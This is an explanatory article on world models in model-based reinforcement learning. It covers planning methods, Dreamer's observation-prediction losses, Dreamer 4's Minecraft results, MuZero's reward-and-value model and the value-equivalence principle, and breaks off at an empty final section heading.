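# World models in model-based reinforcement learning: what they predict, and why the choice of prediction target matters for generalisation

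## What is a world model, and what does an agent do with it?

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. A household robot with such a model can estimate, without touching a cup, where the cup would end up if the robot pushed it to the left. Model-based reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses such predictions to choose its actions, or to train the rule that chooses them. The model may predict what the agent will sense, how much reward it will collect, or an internal code that summarises its situation. No model can represent everything about its surroundings, so its designers must choose what it predicts. That choice may affect how well the agent copes when its task or surroundings change, and researchers disagree about which choice is best.

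Researchers also disagree about what the term means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a narrow usage, meaning a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, with a broader one that covers general-purpose simulators for causal and counterfactual reasoning. Some authors also count video generators that take no actions as input. Such a generator is of limited use to an agent that has to compare two actions because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out, it averages over whatever the people or robots in its training footage happened to do.

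In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. Around 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system paired with a recurrent neural network that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Around the same time, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the name "world model" in 2018. Their neural networks learned a compressed description of a game's images and of how those images change over time, and the two researchers showed that an agent could train entirely inside the simulations these networks produced.

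### States, rewards and the Bellman update

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, which may show only part of the state. It then chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. When observations show only part of the state, the agent must rely on its history of observations and actions, which many systems compress into a vector or code called the latent state. Zhu warns against confusing this learned summary with the environment's true state, since the two need not correspond one to one.

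The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most methods count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. The value of a state under a given policy, V(s), is the expected sum of these discounted rewards when the agent starts in s and follows that policy. Values obey a simple relation: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. A Bellman update turns this relation into a calculation and replaces the old estimate with

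V(s) ← E[ r + γ V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over everything that might happen.

Suppose a robot in a corridor moves forward and receives a reward of −1. It has a 0.8 probability of reaching a doorway, which has an estimated value of 10, and a 0.2 probability of getting stuck on a rug, which has an estimated value of 5. The expected value of the next state is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the new estimate for the corridor is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. If the old estimate was 6, the update raises it by 1.1.

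That calculation needs the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which a model-free agent never learns. It moves forward, sees where it lands, and shifts its estimate a little toward a target based on the result. If it reaches the doorway, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate goes from 6 to 6.2. Many such updates bring the estimate close to the right value, but each one requires a real step in the corridor. A model-based agent learns from experience to predict the results of its moves, and can then keep updating its estimate without moving.

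The difference matters most where experience is hard to collect. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that strong model-free methods for Atari video games used millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes. OpenAI's model-free controller for a robot hand needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn to turn a block around in its fingers. A model can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, but its predictions can be wrong. If an agent fits a model to a fixed set of data and then plans with it, the plan may lead to states that the data never covered, where the predictions are unreliable. Most agents therefore repeat a cycle of acting, refitting the model on what happened and improving the policy.

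The line between model-based and model-free agents is not sharp. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies planning agents and includes a category for those that plan before acting but have no explicit world model. Murphy also cites a theoretical result that any agent able to learn every multi-step goal-reaching task must have learned a world model implicitly. "Model-based" is therefore best read as describing how engineers build an agent, by deliberately training a predictor for it to consult.

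### Planning at the moment of decision

An agent can use its model to choose an action when it reaches a state, which is called decision-time planning. Exhaustive search is rarely possible. With four actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are more than a million action sequences, and far more possible futures if each action can have several outcomes.

In model-predictive control, a method from control engineering, the agent searches over sequences of actions. For each candidate sequence it runs a rollout, a chain of predictions in which each step starts from the model's previous prediction. It adds up the predicted rewards and usually adds an estimate of the final state's value, to account for rewards after the rollout ends. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and searches again, so each search starts from a real observation instead of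 a prediction.

Methods differ in how they find good candidates. The crudest, random shooting, draws action sequences at random and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) refines its sampling over several rounds. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, samples, say, 500 of them, scores each with the model, fits a new Gaussian to the best 50, and samples again. After a few rounds, the samples cluster around sequences with high predicted return. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which Murphy treats as a version of CEM, starts each search from the previous step's solution, shifted forward by one step. In its usual form, it also takes a weighted average of all the candidates instead of keeping only the best, with weights that grow exponentially with predicted return.

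These methods fix the whole sequence of moves in advance, which can be a mistake when outcomes are random. Murphy gives an example with two moves. Going down first always leads to a reward of 20. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, a second move up gives 30 and a move down gives 0; in the other, these rewards are reversed. Any fixed sequence that starts with "up" averages 15, so the planner chooses "down" and gets 20. An agent that planned to observe the state before choosing its second move would go up and get 30 every time. Replanning after the first move does not help the planner, because it has already gone down.

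Monte Carlo tree search avoids this problem by branching on outcomes as well as actions. It suits problems with a limited set of discrete actions, such as board games. The search builds a tree whose root is the current state, and each simulation walks down from the root. In a state s it picks the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Here Q(s, a) is the average return of the simulations that took a in s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search tried a there, and c is a constant. The square-root term is large for actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them, so the search gradually shifts toward the actions with the best averages. When a simulation reaches a state outside the tree, the search adds that state, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update every average along the path to it. After the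 allotted simulations, the agent plays the action with the best average or the most visits. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, ran this search on the known rules of each game, while its successor MuZero runs it on a learned model.

### Planning in the background

This search takes time at every step, so it is too slow when a robot must react quickly to avoid dropping something. In background planning, the agent uses the model ahead of time to generate imagined experience and trains its policy or value estimates on it. When it has to act, it applies the policy without searching.

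Sutton's Dyna is the simplest case. After each real step, the agent updates its value estimates from what happened and records the transition in its model. It then makes a set number of imagined updates. For each one, it picks a state and action from memory, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and applies the same update as if the step had been real. In a standard demonstration, the agent has to cross a maze of 47 squares in which only the goal gives a reward. It needed about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route without imagined updates, about five with five imagined updates per real step, and about three with fifty. Without imagined updates, the agent passes the value of the goal back by roughly one square per episode, whereas imagined updates spread it through much of the maze while the agent is still near the start.

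Dyna's model in that maze is only a table of past transitions. Murphy observes that a single imagined step from such a table is equivalent to replaying a stored memory, so the maze shows only the benefit of reusing experience. A neural network can also predict the results of actions the agent has never tried in a given state, though these predictions can be wrong.

Recent systems often pair a neural model with actor-critic training, in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates values. Training starts from states the agent has really visited. The actor chooses actions, the model predicts the resulting states and rewards for a number of steps, and the critic estimates the value of each imagined state. From these the algorithm computes a target return for each step, working backwards from the end of the rollout:

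G_t = r_t + γ [ (1 − λ) V(s_{t+1}) + λ G_{t+1} ].

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target G relies on the critic's estimate for the next state versus the rewards imagined further along. The critic learns to match G. The actor learns to make an action more likely when G is higher than the critic's estimate and less likely when G is lower. Dyna uses both real and imagined data in this training, while other agents, including the Dreamer family, train the actor on imagined rollouts.

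Whether decision-time or background planning works better depends on the agent's situation. Murphy argues for decision-time planning because engineers can train a model on data without any rewards and then have the agent plan for whatever reward they specify, even one that keeps changing. A policy trained in the background for one reward needs retraining for another. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise credits decision-time planning with fast adaptation, provided the model is accurate. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two styles in domains that require fast responses. Classical forms of decision-time planning did worse than background planning, but modern forms did as well or better, both when the agent learned its model while planning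 and when it had to transfer to a new setting. Many systems combine the two. AlphaZero, for example, trains its policy network on the results of its own tree search, then uses the network to guide the next search.

### Where the model runs and what it learns from

A world model's prediction target is the quantity that its training loss compares with data. Observation prediction trains the model to reproduce or generate what the agent senses, such as the next camera image. Reward-and-value prediction trains it to predict only rewards, values and sometimes the policy. Latent prediction trains it to predict its own encoding of the next observation, as in the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022.

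A model's prediction target is easy to confuse with the space in which it runs its rollouts. Dreamer runs its rollouts in a compact latent state and does not need to generate images while the actor trains. But its training loss measures how well a decoder can rebuild the observed image from that latent state, so training pushes the latent state to encode the image's contents, even those the task does not require. Dreamer therefore fits two categories. Zhu sorts models by rollout space and discusses Dreamer among latent-space models, while Murphy sorts them by target and discusses it among models that predict observations.

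Murphy's summary of existing systems separates the two, and a few of its entries show how they combine. Diamond generates images by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. DreamingV2 is a variant of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images, EfficientZero extends MuZero, and TD-MPC is an agent for continuous control.

| System | Main prediction targets | Rollout space | Use of the model |
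|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Observations | Observations | Background planning |
| Dreamer | Observations | Latent states | Background planning |
| DreamingV2 | Values, own latent states | Latent states | Background planning |
| MuZero | Rewards, values, policy | Latent states | Tree search |
| EfficientZero | Rewards, values, policy, own latent states | Latent states | Tree search |
| TD-MPC | Rewards, values, own latent states | Latent states | Search over sampled action sequences |

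Dreamer and DreamingV2 share a rollout space and a style of planning, so a difference in their scores is evidence about the effect of the prediction target. Dreamer and MuZero differ in both target and planning method, so either could explain a gap between their scores. Diamond and Dreamer both learn from pixels, so comparing them doesn't test pixels against latents as prediction targets. The table also shows that a system can combine targets. Several systems add latent prediction to reward and value prediction, and models that predict observations usually also predict reward, because a planner needs a way to score outcomes.

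### Three senses of generalisation

Claims that one prediction target "generalises better" can refer to quite different tests, which Zhu's notation helps to separate. The variable e stands for the environment, which determines how states change and what the sensors show, and g stands for the task, which determines the reward.

A model may have to generalise to a new policy while e and g stay the same. Suppose a robot learned its model from recordings in which people always walked around the kitchen table, and its planner now evaluates reaching across it. The kitchen and the chore are unchanged, but the model has to predict the results of behaviour that is rare or absent in its data. Every model-based agent has this problem to some degree, because it plans in order to find better behaviour than that which produced the data.

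Task generalisation means succeeding under a new reward when the dynamics stay the same. For example, a robot that has learned to wash dishes may now have to stack them. The model's predictions must contain whatever the new reward depends on, which may not have been known during training.

Environment generalisation means success when e changes, for example when the robot moves to another kitchen with a different layout, different lighting or heavier pans. The agent does not receive e as an input, so it has to infer what kind of place it is in from its observations and the results of its first actions. A model that takes recent history into account can in principle adjust its predictions to the new environment. A robot doing an unfamiliar chore in a stranger's kitchen faces a new policy, a new reward and a new environment together, so a failure there would not by itself show which of them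 was responsible.

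## How does a model that predicts observations work?

The best-known agents that learn by predicting observations belong to the Dreamer family, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. The first Dreamer controlled simulated robots, and DreamerV2 reached human-level scores on Atari games. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same hyperparameters, the settings that engineers usually have to adjust for each new problem. All three use the recurrent state-space model, a design from an earlier agent called PlaNet. Dreamer 4 replaces this design with a much larger video model.

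### The recurrent state-space model

The model keeps a latent state with two parts. The recurrent state h carries information forward from earlier steps, such as the position of a ball that has rolled behind a wall. The stochastic latent z encodes what the current observation adds, such as the direction in which an opponent has just turned. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the DreamerV3 version. At each time step t:

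1. A recurrent network combines the previous latent state with the last action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. The dynamics predictor estimates the stochastic latent from h_t alone, without the new image: ẑ_t ~ p(z_t | h_t).
3. The encoder computes the stochastic latent from h_t and the new image x_t: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
4. The decoder rebuilds the image from both parts of the latent state: x̂_t ~ p(x_t | h_t, z_t).
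5. The reward head predicts the reward from the same two parts, r̂_t ~ p(r_t | h_t, z_t), and a similar head predicts whether the episode continues.

The sign ~ means that the model outputs a probability distribution and samples from it. Sampling helps when several things could happen next. If an opponent may go left or right, a network trained to output one best image tends to average the two into a blur in the middle. The recurrent state-space model can give each direction a probability and sample one in each rollout. In DreamerV2, z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible classes each. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, found that this discrete representation beat a Gaussian one on 42 of 55 Atari games and did worse on eight. They offer several hypotheses for the difference but do not settle on one.

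During a rollout there are no new images, so the model skips the encoder and uses ẑ in place of z. It can also skip the decoder, because the actor and critic take the latent state as input. Generating imagined experience therefore takes little computation. DreamerV2 simulates 2,500 trajectories in parallel on a single graphics processor (GPU). Over 200 million frames of an Atari game, its actor learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

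### The loss

DreamerV3's world model learns by minimising the expected sum, over the steps of a recorded sequence, of

L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep,

where

L_pred = − log p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − log p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − log p(c_t | h_t, z_t),

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(z_t | h_t, x_t)) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ]),

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ sg(p(z_t | h_t)) ]).

The first part of L_pred is the reconstruction term, which is small when the decoder assigns high probability to the image the agent saw. In DreamerV2, this term equals half the sum of the squared pixel errors, plus a constant. The other two parts are small when the model assigns high probability to the actual reward r_t and to the actual value of c_t, which records whether the episode continues.

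L_dyn and L_rep use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two match. If the encoder assigns all its probability to one of four codes and the predictor assigns each code a probability of 1/4, the divergence is ln 4, about 1.39 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The notation sg, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. L_dyn holds the encoder's output fixed and moves the predictor toward it, while L_rep holds the prediction fixed and moves the encoder toward codes that are easier to predict. L_rep has a tenth of L_dyn's weight because the predictor is poor early in training and would otherwise pull the encoder toward bad codes.

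An encoder that gave every image the same code would minimise both KL terms. The reconstruction term prevents this failure, called representation collapse, because the decoder cannot reconstruct different images from identical latent states. The expression max(1, ·) helps prevent a milder loss of information. Once a divergence falls below one nat, reducing it further no longer lowers the loss, so training focuses on the prediction terms.

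The reconstruction term thus encourages the latent state to keep detail, while L_rep discourages it from keeping detail the model cannot predict. Earlier world models needed a different balance between the two terms for each kind of environment. Complex 3D scenes contain much detail irrelevant to control and needed a stronger L_rep, whereas simple games in which single pixels matter needed a weaker one. Hafner and colleagues found that the one-nat threshold and the small weight together let DreamerV3 use the same setting in every environment.

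### Which signal shapes the latent state

The loss trains the latent state on images and rewards together, so either could be responsible for what the state contains. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested this on 14 tasks with two altered versions of DreamerV3. One stopped errors in the reward and value predictions from changing the latent state, and the other stopped reconstruction errors from changing it. They found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. According to their learning curves, the reward and value signals improved it further on only some of the tasks.

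A similar experiment with DreamerV2 suggests how large the effect is. The summary score in the table below is the result for each game as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 and then averaged over 55 Atari games.

| Version of DreamerV2 | Summary score | Games on which it did better / worse / about the same as the full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | |
| Reward errors do not shape the latent state | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
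| Image errors do not shape the latent state | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

Dreamer's latent state evidently gets nearly all its useful content from images. But an agent can play Atari well without reconstructing images, as MuZero does. When Hafner and colleagues blocked the image signal in DreamerV2, the only task signals left to shape the latent state were rewards and episode endings, whereas MuZero also learns from values and the results of its search. DreamerV3's experiment included value predictions, and reconstruction still mattered most. But both experiments removed a signal the agent was designed around and did not replace it. Other researchers have built Dreamer variants that replace reconstruction with latent prediction or other targets.

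Some scores rose without the reward signal, so Hafner and colleagues suggest that a representation not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. Their experiment could not test this because each agent played the same game with the same rewards in training and evaluation. In later experiments, DreamerV2 failed to adapt when the reward changed.

### Models that generate each frame

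Some agents, unlike Dreamer, generate each future observation during a rollout and feed it back into the model. SimPLe, which Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early example on Atari. Its network predicts the next frame from the previous four frames and a discrete latent variable. A standard model-free algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then learns from the generated frames as if they came from the game.

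The usual test of such agents is Atari 100k, in which an agent plays each of 26 games for about two hours. Hafner and colleagues report that SimPLe averaged 33 and DreamerV3 averaged 125, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. SimPLe took the equivalent of five days on one GPU, and DreamerV3 took a tenth of a day. The two agents differ in network design, policy training and much else, so the gap doesn't measure how much latent rollouts contribute.

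Token-based world models first learn to compress an image into a short sequence of discrete symbols, called tokens, and to rebuild the image from them. A second network then predicts the tokens of the next observation, much as a language model predicts words. IRIS, an agent that uses this method to play Atari games, averaged 105 on the same benchmark. *M³* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to continuous control and symbolic maps. Among world-model agents that do not search at decision time, its agent was the first to reach a human-level median score on Atari 100k.

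Compressing an image into discrete codes can drop details that the policy needs. Eloi Alonso and colleagues argue that such details matter in *Diffusion for World Modeling: Visual Details Matter in Atari*, their 2024 paper on the DIAMOND agent. DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion model, which learns to recover a clean frame from one with random noise added, given the preceding frames and actions. To generate a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several passes. Alonso and colleagues also trained DIAMOND as a playable simulator of one level of the shooting game Counter-Strike. The claim that visual details matter is about how much detail a rollout should keep, and it doesn't settle whether images are the right prediction target.

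### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

Getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft is a standard test of long-term behaviour. The player must cut wood, craft a series of tools and dig deep underground, and the game generates a new world each time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3 learned to do it by trial and error, with simplified crafting commands and blocks that broke faster than normal. After 100 million steps, it found diamonds in 0.4 per cent of episodes.

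In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) made the problem harder for Dreamer 4. It had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and learn only from recordings, without practising in Minecraft itself. The recordings were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, which OpenAI had collected for its Minecraft agent, VPT. Learning from a fixed set of recordings matters for robots, because a half-trained robot that practises in the real world can damage itself or its surroundings.

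Dreamer 4's world model has two parts. One, the tokenizer, compresses each frame into 256 vectors of 32 numbers, about 84 times fewer numbers than the frame has colour values. It learns by reconstructing whole images after a random share of their patches, up to 90 per cent, has been removed. Its loss combines the squared pixel error with LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a vision network extracts from them.

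The researchers then freeze the tokenizer and train the dynamics model, a transformer (the type of network used in large language models), to predict the encoding of each frame from earlier encodings and actions. Training mixes the true encoding z₁ with random noise z₀:

z̃ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁.

The signal level τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean encoding. The network produces an estimate ẑ₁ of the clean encoding, and in the simplest case the loss is

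(0.9τ + 0.1) ‖ẑ₁ − z₁‖².

The weight in front reduces the influence of very noisy inputs, from which the network can predict little more than an average. Although this loss compares encodings rather than pixels, observation prediction still determines what the latent state contains, because the tokenizer learned those encodings only by reconstructing images and the dynamics training cannot change them.

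A plain diffusion model was also too slow for Minecraft, which runs at 20 frames a second. With 64 passes per frame, it generated only 0.8 frames a second. Cutting this to four passes raised the Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of how far generated videos are from real ones, from 306 to 875. Dreamer 4's network also receives the size of the pass as an input and learns to do in one large pass what two smaller ones would do, which gave a distance of 329 with four passes. Computing the loss on the clean encodings, as above, reduced the distance from 326 to 151. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the usual method of predicting the direction from noise to data leaves fine-grained errors that accumulate from frame to frame. The finished model reached a distance of 57 at 21 frames a second.

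This model becomes an agent with the addition of an input that specifies a task and heads that predict actions and rewards. The policy first learns by imitating the contractors on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace. During this stage, clips chosen for their success are left out of the dynamics loss to avoid making the model's predictions too optimistic. The policy then improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations, while the world model stays fixed. Each update depends on whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than the value head predicted, but not on how much better or worse, so tasks with large returns do not dominate. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation.

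Hafner and colleagues evaluated each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item. The VPT agent had learned from 270,000 hours of web video. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, to imitate the contractors.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
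| VPT | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation starting from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from offline data alone, though it did so in only seven episodes. The last two rows isolate the effect of training in imagination. This training made little difference for the stone pickaxe, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time to reach one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The three imitation rows suggest that learning to predict Minecraft video prepares a model better for acting in Minecraft than Gemma's general training does. However, the world model had trained on all the recordings, while the other two imitators trained only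 on the parts relevant to the tasks. The study also included no model of similar size that predicts rewards or its own latent states, so its results don't establish that images were the best target.

During evaluation, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of subtasks, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks, so it did not have to work out the route to a diamond itself. The list made a large difference. An imitation policy built on the same kind of world model crafted an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of episodes with task inputs and 0.1 per cent without them.

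*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a single model that generates images of possible future observations and reasons about them before it acts, whereas Dreamer 4 imagines futures only during training. Agima can plan several steps without feedback and compare alternative futures, and it worked beyond its training configurations in four environments. After further reinforcement learning, it planned ahead only after a failure and compared futures mainly at critical decisions.

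### How a small object can disappear

A reconstruction loss adds up the errors in all pixels and gives each pixel the same weight, whatever it shows. Suppose a game's frame has 64 × 64 greyscale pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and shows a white ball that fills one pixel on a black background. Leaving out the ball adds ½ × 1² = 0.5 to DreamerV2's loss. An error of 0.02 in every pixel, too faint for most people to notice, adds ½ × 4,096 × 0.02² ≈ 0.82. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by slightly improving the background than by drawing the ball, even if the ball decides every point in the game.

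Video Pinball was the one game on which DreamerV2 did clearly worse than the model-free agents it was compared with. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the ball occupies a single pixel, so omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error. DreamerV3 also reconstructs images, yet it scored about 940,000 on Video Pinball against MuZero's 775,000, so models trained by reconstruction do not always fail to represent the ball. DreamerV3 had a larger network and a different balance of losses, and either could account for the improvement.

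The amount of data may matter as well. After two hours of play, DreamerV3 scored −4 at Pong and 10 at Breakout, two games where the player must track a small ball, while the human tester scored 15 and 30. After 200 million frames, it scored 20 and 384. This fits the idea that the latent state includes a small object only after the model has learned to reconstruct everything else. But IRIS also reconstructs images, and it scored 15 and 84 after only two hours of play. SPR, which does not reconstruct images, scored −5 at Pong, so agents without reconstruction can also start slowly at that game.

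One remedy is to add another prediction target. *Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ et al., 2025) adds a loss for predicting embeddings over time to DreamerV3, and reports better results on Atari 100k and on a control benchmark with distracting visuals. Another remedy is to represent each frame with more vectors. Increasing the number from 64 to 256 in Dreamer 4 reduced the Fréchet Video Distance from 91 to 57, and its developers credit the extra capacity with better predictions of complex interactions. Extra capacity makes it easier for the model to keep the ball, but the loss still gives the ball's pixels no more weight than any others.

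### Why predict observations anyway?

Images supply far more training signal than rewards do. In DreamerV3's version of Minecraft, an episode could last 36,000 steps, and the agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, plus tiny rewards for changes in health. It also received an image with 12,288 colour values at each step. An agent that has not yet cut its first log has almost no rewards to learn from, but it can already learn how the view changes when it turns or walks. Much of this signal may be irrelevant to the task, but it can be collected without knowing the task in advance.

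Much of the video used to train a world model does not need a record of the actions. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but gave it the actions for only 100 of them. They then measured how well it predicted the effects of actions, on a scale from 0 per cent for a model trained without actions to 100 per cent for one trained with all of them. It scored 85 per cent on one measure of image similarity and 100 per cent on another. In a second experiment, the model saw video from every part of the game but received actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. It still scored 76 per cent in the Nether and 80 per cent in the End, two regions that look quite different. It needed the video from those regions to do this. A model trained only on the Overworld predicted poorly when it started from an image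 of the Nether.

People can also check a model by looking at its predictions. Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside each of several Minecraft world models, with the model generating every frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, five in Oasis and none in Lucid. In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks. An agent trained in that model could have learned to rely on buildings that would never appear in the real game, and a table of average errors might not have revealed the problem. Inspection is less direct for an agent such as Dreamer, whose actor receives the latent state rather than the decoded picture, but it can still expose specific faults. In Dreamer 4's generated video, items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. These items fill only a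 small part of the screen, but they determine what the player can craft.

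## How does a model that predicts only rewards and values work?

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a world model that is trained to predict rewards, values and a policy, but not images. Its latent state can leave out anything that does not help with those predictions. The theory of value equivalence describes when such a model is good enough to plan with.

### MuZero's three functions

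Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the model from three functions, which a single loss trains together:

1. The encoder h turns recent observations into a latent state: z_0 = h(o_1, …, o_t). On Atari it takes the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them, and outputs a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell.
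2. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state: (r̂_k, z_k) = g(z_{k−1}, a_k).
3. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value: (p_k, v_k) = f(z_k).

The agent chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, with latent states as the nodes of the tree. The predicted policy steers the search toward promising moves, and the predicted value scores each new node. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

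AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to find the legal moves at every node of its search tree and to detect when a game has ended. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can try an illegal move or play on after checkmate. The network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training data. It also learns to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

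### The loss over several steps

To train the model, the algorithm picks a position from a recorded game, encodes it, and applies the dynamics function K times using the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5 throughout. The loss is

L = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ ℓ_r(r_{t+k}, r̂_k) + ℓ_v(G_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p_k) ] + c‖θ‖².

The reward term compares each predicted reward with the reward the agent received. It has an effect only from k = 1, because the encoder alone predicts no reward. The policy term compares the predicted policy with π, the share of visits that each move received when the agent searched from that position. The last term discourages large network weights. The value term uses the target

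G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n} + γ^n ν_{t+n},

where ν is the value that the search estimated n steps later. On Atari n is 10, and in board games the target is simply the final result.

The frames recorded after time t affect the loss only through the rewards that came with them and the searches that the agent ran from them. No term compares a prediction with an observation, or z_k with the latent state that the encoder would compute from those later frames. If two rooms differ only in their wallpaper, the encoder can give them the same latent state without increasing the loss. In Video Pinball, by contrast, the ball fills only one pixel, but its position affects the coming score, so training pushes the latent state to include it.

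MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. After 20 billion frames of training on Atari, it reached a median score of 2,041 per cent across 57 games, on a scale where a human tester scores 100 per cent. R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time, reached 1,921 per cent. A second version of MuZero, which repeats its search on old games to obtain new training targets, reached 731 per cent after 200 million frames, compared with 431 per cent for the best model-free agent with that much data.

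Part of this success comes from the search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's loss with a standard model-free one, keeping the network size and amount of training the same, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They conjecture that the search provides a stronger training signal. They did not train a version that also reconstructed images, so their scores do not show whether omitting reconstruction improves MuZero's planning.

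### When two models are equivalent

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal account of what such a model has to get right. Let T_π v be the result of applying the Bellman update for policy π to the function v in every state, using the environment's true rewards and probabilities. Let T̃_π v be the same calculation with the model's rewards and probabilities. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

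T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

In the earlier corridor example, a robot reached a doorway worth 10 with probability 0.8 and a rug worth 5 with probability 0.2, so the next state was worth 9 on average. A model that instead predicts the robot will certainly reach a charging point worth 9 is wrong about the next state, but it gives the same Bellman update, so it is value equivalent for this value function. If a second value function makes the doorway worth 20 and leaves the other values unchanged, the true average is 17 but the model's is still 9, so the model is not value equivalent for that function.

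Adding a policy or function can only remove models from the equivalent set. The true model always remains, because it gives the right update for every policy and function. With enough policies and functions, it is the only model left. Suppose the rewards are known and a policy always chooses action a. The update for a function v at state s then fixes the sum of p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) over all next states, which is one linear equation in the unknown probabilities. Each further function gives a new equation, unless it is a weighted sum of the functions already used. With as many independent functions as there are states, the equations have only one solution.

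Grimm and colleagues put an upper limit on how much freedom remains. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of equivalent transition models has at most

|S| ( |S||A| − mk )

dimensions, meaning numbers that can still vary freely. Take 100 states and 4 actions. A transition model then consists of 400 probability distributions, one for each pair of state and action, and each has 99 free numbers because its probabilities add up to 1. That makes 39,600 dimensions with no constraint. Four policies that each always choose a different action give m = 4. With k = 10 functions, at most 100 × (400 − 40) = 36,000 dimensions remain, so a model can match ten functions exactly and still be wrong about most of the environment's dynamics. With k = 100 the limit is 0, and only the true model is left.

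### What a small model should get right

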